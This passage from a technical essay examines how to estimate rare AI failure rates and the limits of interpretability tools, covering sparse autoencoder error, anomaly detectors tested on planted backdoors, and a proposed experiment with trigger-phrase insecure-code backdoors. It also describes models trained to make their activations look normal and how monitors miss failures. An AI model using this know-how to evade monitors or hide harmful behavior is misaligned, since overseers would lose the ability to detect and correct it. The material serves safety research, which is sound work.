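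Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but it needs no understanding and would be impossible for a large model. Proofs that relied more on the explanation took far less computation and guaranteed less:

| Method of proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
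| Also find the worst case for some components separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path calculations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The guarantee weakens partly because the components' worst cases may never occur on the same input. Suppose one component contributes 0 on input A and 5 on input B, while another contributes 5 on A and 0 on B. Their total is always 5, but a proof that adds up each component's separate minimum can guarantee only a total of 0.

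Small errors with no known structure are even harder to bound. The table that determines how much attention each number receives is a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation describes the product well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

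A hundred errors of size 0.1 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but to only about 1 if their signs are random. If the correct answer scores 3 higher than the next-best answer, random errors will rarely change the outcome, but a worst-case proof has to allow for the full 10. A deep network has many more than a hundred places for such errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

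Among proofs that used the same approximation of attention, the guarantees were tighter for networks that the approximation described more accurately. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a precise and accurate explanation yields a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof.

The method is still far from useful for estimating failure rates. With its best shortcut, it guarantees only that a single-layer network fails on at most 4.7 percent of inputs, which is nearly 60 times the true rate. It also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for finding the largest number but not for avoiding dangerous behavior. Its great advantage is that the guarantee covers untested inputs. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case.

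### Assuming that the rest is noise

ARC works on the typical case. Its researchers start from a simple presumption, such as that two events are independent, and revise it only when they find structure that contradicts it.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of 1 in a million. If the structure of the model and its inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

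The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 1 in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. The connection may come from the inputs rather than the model. Users who write one kind of unusual request may also tend to write another, and studying the weights would not reveal that. ARC accepts that researchers must learn such facts about the inputs from samples. It considers this safer than sampling the model's behavior, because training may have optimized the model to look good to its overseers, whereas nothing has optimized the outside world in that way.

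ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a program accepts about a billion inputs, and a simple argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. A researcher tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. An estimate based on sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 in a billion, because it includes the 100 observed outputs but keeps the average for the other inputs at 0 until someone finds a structural reason for the 1s.

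This rule prevents a clean test record from creating false confidence, but it doesn't guarantee a safe estimate of r. If researchers overlook a circuit that causes failures, they fall back on the original presumption, which may be far too low. The presumption that an SAE's reconstruction error is noise is already doubtful, since Engels and colleagues could predict much of the error from the activation itself. That presumption would be least safe after training against a dictionary, which could push harmful behavior into the unexplained part.

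### Progress on estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested typical-case methods on small transformers, estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. Two of their four methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for the bias this introduces. The other two extrapolate from ordinary activations. One of these splits each activation into a part that favors the token and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. This turns 10,000 activations into 100 million combinations, but the calculation assumes the two parts are independent. According to Hilton's talk, methods that use the model's internals beat ordinary sampling.

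*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined how these methods go wrong. It used three models, with one, two and four layers, and tokens whose true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton had measured those probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. For the rarest tokens, the methods that search for inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. The pairing method usually overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

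Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. It starts with a population of artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them and repeats. If each of nine rounds keeps a tenth of the population, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those of the pairing method but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attributed to their assumption about how often extreme activations occur.

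Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better on two models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the pairing method did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety case would usually call for the heavier penalty on underestimates, which favors the pairing method.

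ARC's main result of 2026 is a method for estimating the average output of an untrained network without running it on any input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They describe the activations in each layer by their averages, their correlations and a limited number of statistics that capture departures from a bell curve, and use these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

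The advantage was greater for rare events. N samples provide almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent, using a similar amount of computation to N samples. For 300,000 tests, that would be a probability of about 1 in 30 million.

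The method works because random networks have little structure, so a few statistics describe them well. Training can make particular high-order relationships important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information by recording structure as training adds it. By 2025, its researchers had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

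### Extrapolating from sampled behavior

A third approach looks for a trend in the model's outputs without trying to describe the remainder. Jones and others proposed one such method in 2025. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given harmful behavior if someone asks it repeatedly. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows as the number of queries rises from an evaluation to full deployment.

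Suppose, as a simplified example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10 million, and the riskiest of 10,000 has 1 in a million. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million queries would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The evaluation gives this forecast even if it produced no harmful answers in ordinary use, in which case a count of failures would be zero.

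The forecast includes failures caused by the unexplained part, because the elicitation probabilities reflect everything the model does. It relies on the riskiest future queries continuing the trend, which might happen with a jailbreak that works a little better with each added sentence. But a backdoor's elicitation probability can be practically zero on every query without the trigger and close to 1 on every query with it, which would leave no trend to extrapolate.

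Researchers can also make failures more frequent on purpose. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and others (2026), who steer a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers to a given query more often. Angell and others then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needs far fewer samples than waiting for the unsteered model to fail, but researchers have to choose the query and the harmful behavior first.

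### Completeness uncertainty and residual doubts

Nuclear engineers have long had to make decisions with incomplete risk models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on risk assessment distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: uncertainty about numbers, such as how often a pump fails; uncertainty about which equations to use; and uncertainty about what the analysis omits, called completeness uncertainty.

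Some omissions are deliberate. If a study of a reactor leaves out earthquakes, analysts can make a pessimistic estimate of the missing risk and show that it is too small to affect the decision. If they can't, they can limit the decisions they use the study for. Other omissions are unknown, so nobody can calculate the risk they add. For these, the regulator relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring of the plant in operation.

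A dictionary's remainder falls between the two. Researchers know that it exists, can measure it on any input and can see where it enters a computation, but they don't know what it does. A pessimistic estimate that treats every prediction that changes under reconstruction as a possible failure would be far too high with current dictionaries. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, for example, it would count half of the test prompts.

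In a safety case, assurance engineers write down each reason to doubt a claim and look for evidence against the doubt. If they can't remove it, they record it as a residual doubt and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For an AI agent, engineers might record that known mechanisms cause 1 failure in a million tasks, that nobody has estimated the rate of failures from other causes, and that 300,000 tests without a failure limit the total rate to 1 in 100,000 if deployment resembles testing. Because it's uncertain whether deployment will resemble testing, the developer might then deny the agent access to payment systems.

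Recording the doubt does little if it has no such consequence. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision. They want developers to identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk and keep revising the case until they retire the system. A case that reported the 1-in-a-million figure without r would be paper safety, however good the research behind the figure.

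### Finding failures and ruling them out

Auditors who use an incomplete dictionary to find a suspicious circuit can confirm the problem by changing the circuit and watching what the model does, even if they understand nothing else in the network. But to rule out dangerous mechanisms, they need to know how likely they were to find one if it existed.

Suppose auditors believe there is a 10 percent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. They search and find nothing. What they should believe afterwards depends on how often their search would have succeeded:

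| Chance that the search reveals an existing mechanism | Chance that a mechanism is present after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, for example, the two ways to get a clean result have probabilities of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and 0.9, so the remaining risk is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3 percent. If a dictionary covers 60 percent of ordinary mechanisms but only 20 percent of dangerous ones, auditors who rely on the 60 percent figure will underestimate the remaining risk by about half.

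Auditors don't know which row applies to them, because they can't count the mechanisms they missed. They can plant mechanisms in a test model and record how many a second team finds. This gives a detection rate for planted mechanisms, but those may be easier or harder to find than mechanisms that arise in training.

### One layer or a complete account

One response to these limits is to use interpretability as one of several safeguards. A probe can use little enough compute to run on every request and pass suspicious cases to a slower review, and a dictionary can suggest causes of strange behavior that other methods then confirm. On this view, neither internal nor external methods will give very high confidence in the safety of an extremely capable system, so developers should combine them.

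The benefit of combining safety checks depends on whether they miss different failures. Suppose a feature monitor misses 20 percent of failures and a review of the model's outputs misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 2 percent. If every failure the review misses also depends on the unexplained part of the model and is missed by the monitor, together they miss 10 percent, and the monitor adds nothing. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates without checking for overlap would be giving such a guarantee.

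The other response is to aim for an explanation complete enough to make r negligible. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalize beyond their training data. If the conjecture is false, people may never be able to explain part of the remainder.

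ARC pursues completeness without relying on that conjecture. It expects a full explanation to be as large as the network and possibly just as unreadable, and wants an algorithm to use that explanation to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Even an algorithm might be unable to extract the explanation from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. This is one reason ARC wants to observe structure as it forms during training. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that if some things in a network have no explanation, it is unclear where researchers should draw the line between those and the things they still need to explain. In a later comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that in 2026 it had much clearer answers to most of the questions under discussion than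 it had in 2025.

A complete account exists for some extremely small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a 10-parameter network whose task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. The network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. In the cases where it can go wrong, the two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it errs only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring the rate by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs. The calculation is a failure model in the full engineering sense because it gives the mechanism of failure, the conditions that trigger it and its rate.

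Of the networks in the collection, the largest that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers also worked hard on one with 432, which correctly finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 percent of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, including some that keep track of the largest number so far. But most of the others have denser connections, and small errors in the explanation mattered more for the more complex neurons. Using the same ideas, the researchers built a larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. They still could not calculate how often the trained network fails as accurately as they could measure it by running the network.

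## Shrinking the remainder and using it as a warning

Complete accounts exist only for networks with a few dozen parameters, so any failure model of a large language model will leave a remainder. Researchers can try to shrink it in the areas that matter most. They can also treat a large error as a warning that the dictionary does not cover the model's input.

### Training new features on the error

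A general SAE uses most of its features on common concepts. In 2024, Muhamed and others therefore trained specialized SAEs on text from a chosen domain to find rare concepts that general SAEs miss. Retraining an SAE this way takes a lot of computation and can destroy features it had already learned.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid both problems by leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a second, much smaller one on its errors. For each activation x from the chosen domain, the original SAE produces a reconstruction x̂, and the second SAE learns to rebuild the error e = x − x̂ from features of its own. Adding its output, ê, to the original reconstruction gives

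x = x̂ + ê + e₂

where e₂ is what both SAEs miss. The first SAE has already accounted for much of the common content, so that content competes less for the second SAE's slots. The second SAE's decoder also has no constant term, so it adds nothing to inputs that activate none of its features.

Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens of text for each of three domains. Each second SAE had 1,024 features and added about five active features to the original's 50 or so. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance left unexplained changed as follows:

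| Text | Original SAE | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% |
| United Nations debates | 30.7% | 22.6% |
| General web text | 28.1% | 28.1–28.3% |

Retraining the whole SAE on the debates worked better for that domain, leaving only 15 percent unexplained, but it raised the unexplained share of general text to 48.5 percent.

The second SAE brought coverage of these domains to about the level of ordinary web text. Some error remains, and part of it may be the kind that adding features does not remove.

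To use this method, a developer has to know which domain to sample. Russian and chemistry are easy to name and find in bulk. Activations from a model committing sabotage are much harder to collect, and for a failure that nobody has anticipated, there is no domain to sample. Training the second SAE on all kinds of text would avoid the choice, but its features would capture the most common errors, as in any larger dictionary.

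Better training methods don't require a choice of domain, but their gains have been modest. Zhuo and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder with ten active features in every layer left less than 4 percent of the variance unexplained in the last layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, but more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder move active features to the harder layers reduced the error there by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, but the average error over all layers fell only from 27.6 to 27.1 percent.

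In another design they tested, a technical choice can push features, especially rare ones, into the remainder. During training, the transcoder keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of text. No such batch exists when the transcoder is in use, so researchers estimate a fixed threshold for each feature from the training batches in which it was active. A feature tends to be active in bursts, so these batches are the ones where it was strongest, and the threshold comes out too high, most of all for rare features. With these thresholds, the transcoder used fewer features than in training, and its error rose from 27.0 to 29.0 percent.

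### Parts that leave nothing out

An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so an attribution graph that uses every neuron as a node needs no error nodes for the MLPs and has a replacement score of 1.0. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines how well such graphs work with only some of the neurons.

Neuron graphs have to leave out most neurons because the full graph is too large to read. A model with 30 layers and 10,000 neurons per layer would have 300,000 neurons at every token position. Keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons in each layer makes the graph manageable, but everything the other neurons contribute becomes a new remainder. With 10 to 100 active parts, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than those built from TopK transcoders.

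Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did. They replaced MLP outputs with the contributions of the most active neurons, corrected by a single trained matrix. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was lower than with transcoders, even though the neurons left much more variance unexplained. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

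The neurons' main weakness is that they are harder to interpret. They were about as clear in meaning as transcoder features on the text where they were most active, but less clear over their full range of activity, because the same neuron responds to several concepts. Neurons also did badly on narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text on which each was most active. The feature was active on the phrase itself in 75.6 percent of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

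Each of these phrases is rare on its own, and the concept behind a dangerous failure might be rare too. A graph of all the neurons would include whatever caused the failure, but the cause might be spread over many neurons that people associate with other things. The replacement score would be perfect, but there would still be no mechanism to list in a failure model.

A related problem with enlarging a transcoder is that most of the added features may not reappear when it is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in a second training run. A transcoder with 32,000 features had about 9,800 such features, and one with a million had about 22,000. The larger transcoder was about 30 times the size but had little more than twice as many repeatable features. In both, many of the repeatable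 features each matched a single neuron. The features that don't repeat may still be useful for describing activations, but a list of mechanisms that changes with every training run is a weak basis for a failure model.

Researchers can also divide up the network's weights instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues treat this approach, called parameter decomposition, as one of four families of methods for recovering features. If the components add up to the original weights, the full decomposition leaves nothing out. But to explain a particular output, researchers would want to use only the few components that matter for it. The output computed from those few will generally differ from the full model's, and that difference is again a remainder.

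Developers can also train a weight-sparse model, in which most weights are fixed at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Its circuits can be small enough to read without approximation. But they explain the sparse model, which may be less capable than an ordinary model trained with the same resources. Using it to explain an existing dense model would require a translation between the two, which would have its own error.

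In all these methods, covering more of the network means examining more parts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) provides figures for SAEs. On image captions processed by Gemma 3 4B, an SAE with 8,192 features had a residual of 0.280 with 32 active features, 0.242 with 64 and 0.215 with 128. Quadrupling the number of active features therefore removed less than a quarter of the residual. A fair comparison between methods would fix the number of parts to be interpreted, because otherwise researchers can reduce the measured remainder by adding parts that nobody understands.

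### A large error as a warning

The remainder might be useful even where nobody can explain it. Researchers were using reconstruction error to detect unusual inputs before SAEs became popular in interpretability. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), such methods assume that a model trained to reconstruct normal data will reconstruct normal inputs more accurately than anomalies. An SAE-based detector would measure the length of e on every input and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. It would not need feature labels or examples of dangerous behavior.

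This is one version of a broader idea called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes its goal as flagging outputs that a model produces through abnormal internal processes, even if the outputs look correct. The developer collects trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. For each new input, a detector then estimates whether the model is using the same processes. The detector can flag an unusual process that nobody understands yet, and interpretability researchers can study the flagged cases afterwards.

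Researchers usually test these detectors on backdoors because models that became deceptive on their own are hard to obtain. The detectors are meant to catch more than backdoors, though. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) notes that backdoor detection typically assumes the behavior is triggered by a rare code word or pattern in the input, whereas anomaly detection makes no assumption about the trigger.

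*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier experiment on models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both test sets were harder than the trusted examples, so a detector that only recognized unfamiliar questions would have failed.

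Knowledge of mechanisms has not reliably improved such detectors. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes several new detectors based on estimates of how much each part of a model affects its output. None consistently beat simpler methods that use only activations. The detectors worked better when they scored whole batches of inputs together, which is more useful for finding a change in a model's general behavior than for finding one rare failure.

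Keenan and colleagues detect anomalies without using activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss changes on the trusted examples and on the output being checked. If the same processes produce both, the losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation signals an anomaly. On language models with planted backdoors, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98, including on models trained to make their activations look normal. An alarm based on SAE error depends on activations, so this kind of training could defeat it.

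### Tests of error as a signal

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) shows that the error can contain evidence of anomalies in product photographs. The method starts with a detector that compares each patch of a photograph with the most similar patch from photographs of normal products. An SAE then splits the difference between the two patches into features, such as bent pins or glare.

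Across 40 product categories, the original detector had an AUROC of 0.872. Keeping only what the SAE could reconstruct lowered this to 0.837, which means the share of normal and defective product pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 13 to 16 percent. The SAE error alone scored 0.870, almost as high as the original detector.

The error did so well partly because the SAE captured so little. It had only 64 features, the researchers usually trained it on about 20 photographs, and its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the true differences. De Santis and colleagues kept the error when they edited the features because new defects may not resemble those in the training photographs, which is a good reason not to discard the remainder. But the vectors in this experiment already measured how far a patch was from normal, so the result does not show that the error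 of an ordinary dictionary would be a good warning sign.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested error size as an alarm in language models. For each of six models, they collected about 206,000 examples of safe behavior and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activation at the last token of each response. They sorted the examples into clusters with similar features and adapted the SAE slightly to each cluster. The alarm score for a new response was the length of the error left by the SAE for its cluster. The unsafe examples in the test involved hateful language, attacks meant to get around safety training, and requests for harmful content.

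On the five larger models, the score had an average AUROC of 0.909. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of safe responses, it detected 45 to 72 percent of unsafe ones. Two standard statistical methods that use activations without an SAE had average AUROCs of 0.893 and 0.903, so the SAE added little. A probe trained on labeled unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99.

The results were much worse when Chen and colleagues added harmless text of kinds missing from the safe training data, such as ordinary requests for help. Across the six models, the AUROC fell to between 0.31 and 0.48. A score below 0.5 means unsafe examples tended to have smaller errors than harmless ones. The errors reflected how unfamiliar the text was, and some harmless text was less familiar than the unsafe text.

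Chen and colleagues fixed this by adjusting the score separately for each cluster, which raised the AUROC to between 0.976 and 0.990. The adjustment used labels for 1 percent of the unsafe examples and 1 percent of the unfamiliar harmless ones. It works because the two kinds mostly fall into different clusters. But 1 percent of the unsafe data was about 3,000 examples, and a developer has no examples of a failure that nobody has anticipated. With about ten examples of each kind, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

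Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined the size of the error with how unusual the active features are:

score = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ aᵢ ln[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here, s is the median error on the training data, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1 in 1,000 adds about 6.9 times its activation.

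One test of the score used a small model trained only on children's stories without typos. The score distinguished altered stories from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.815 when 20 percent of the words contained a typo, and 0.999 when 80 percent did. The score is therefore better at detecting very unusual text than small changes, though none of these inputs was dangerous.

Suresh and colleagues also compared jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3.1 8B with jailbreaks that failed. This is closer to a matched comparison, because both groups are strange prompts written to get around the model's safeguards. A classifier based on the number of additional active features was right 67.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. The classifier did not use the reconstruction error, but its modest accuracy suggests that detecting an attempted attack is easier than detecting whether the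 safeguards fail.

The named features can also reveal unfamiliar inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector for image models that discards the SAE's decoder after training, so it cannot calculate reconstruction error and relies entirely on the features.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good alarm is usually wrong if the failures it looks for are rare. Suppose a model receives 100 million inputs, of which one in a million, or 100, lead to a dangerous failure. An alarm flags 1 percent of all inputs, and these include 90 percent of the dangerous ones:

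- Flagged inputs: 1,000,000
- Dangerous inputs among them: 90
- Share of flags that are real: 90 / 1,000,000, or about 1 in 11,000

The results from Chen and colleagues would give a lower figure. If an alarm flags 5 percent of safe inputs and detects 60 percent of failures that occur once in a million inputs, only about 1 flag in 83,000 is real. Unfamiliar harmless inputs would lower that fraction further. Another detector in the same study scores inputs by how far their features are from those of typical safe examples, not by the error. When its threshold was set to flag 5 percent of familiar safe examples, it flagged 12 to 92 percent of unfamiliar harmless ones, depending on the model.

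People could not review a million flags, but an alarm could still serve as a fast first filter. In the first example, flagged inputs are 90 times as likely to be dangerous as inputs in general. Suppose a slower automated check then detects 90 percent of the dangerous inputs it receives and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the second would pass on 81 dangerous inputs and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1 in 13 of its flags would be correct.

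Reviewing alarms cannot catch a failure that never raises one. If a user talks a model into misusing ordinary skills, a dictionary may reconstruct the activations with little error. A small error can also contain the crucial information, as in the earlier example of a recipe with a dangerous extra step. If half of all failures come with a large error, and an alarm detects 90 percent of those, it detects only 45 percent of all failures this way. Without a collection of real failures, a developer cannot know what fraction come with a large error.

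### A test with planted failures

To test whether failures depend unusually heavily on the remainder, researchers could plant failures at known frequencies. The study of language-switching backdoors already varied how often triggers appeared in an SAE's training data. A fuller test would also vary the dictionary's size and compare each failure with matched ordinary inputs.

Suppose researchers train a coding model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains one of several secret phrases. They then train two dictionaries, one with 100,000 features and one with 10 million, on the model's activations over a billion tokens of text. One phrase appears about 100,000 times in this text, another about 1,000 times and a third about 10 times.

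Each failing prompt needs two matched prompts. In one, an equally rare phrase makes the model do something harmless, such as adding a comment to the code. This controls for the rarity of the trigger. In the other, the user openly asks for an example of insecure code, which controls for the output. For every prompt, the researchers would build an attribution graph and calculate R, the share of influence that starts in error nodes.

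By Anthropic's rough rule, a concept that appears once in N tokens needs a dictionary of about N working features. If the argument about competition for slots is right, and the model represents each phrase with its own direction, R should compare with the open request for insecure code as follows:

| Frequency of the phrase | 100,000 features | 10 million features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | About the same | About the same |
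| 1 in 1 million tokens | Higher | About the same |
| 1 in 100 million tokens | Higher | Higher |

If R were no higher for failures in any of the six cases, the model would probably be producing them from common features. If R were equally high in both dictionaries at every frequency, the failures would depend on something that adding features does not capture. If R were the same for the failures and the harmless rare behavior, it would be explained by rarity rather than danger. A failure model would still miss the failures, but developers could safely study the problem in harmless behaviors.

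The test could need as few as 200 pairs of matched prompts. If the difference in R between matched prompts has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 200 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.014, which is small enough to detect an average difference of 0.05.

R alone would not settle this, because it has the same gaps as the replacement score. The researchers should also replace the error vectors in a failing run with those from a matched run and check whether the model still writes insecure code. They could use the same prompts to measure how many failures an alarm based on error size would detect and how often it would flag the harmless rare behavior.

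The main weakness is that planted failures may get their own directions more often than natural ones do. Researchers could check how much this matters by planting the same failure in several ways, such as mixing it into the original training text, adding it in later fine-tuning, or rewarding it without showing the model an example.
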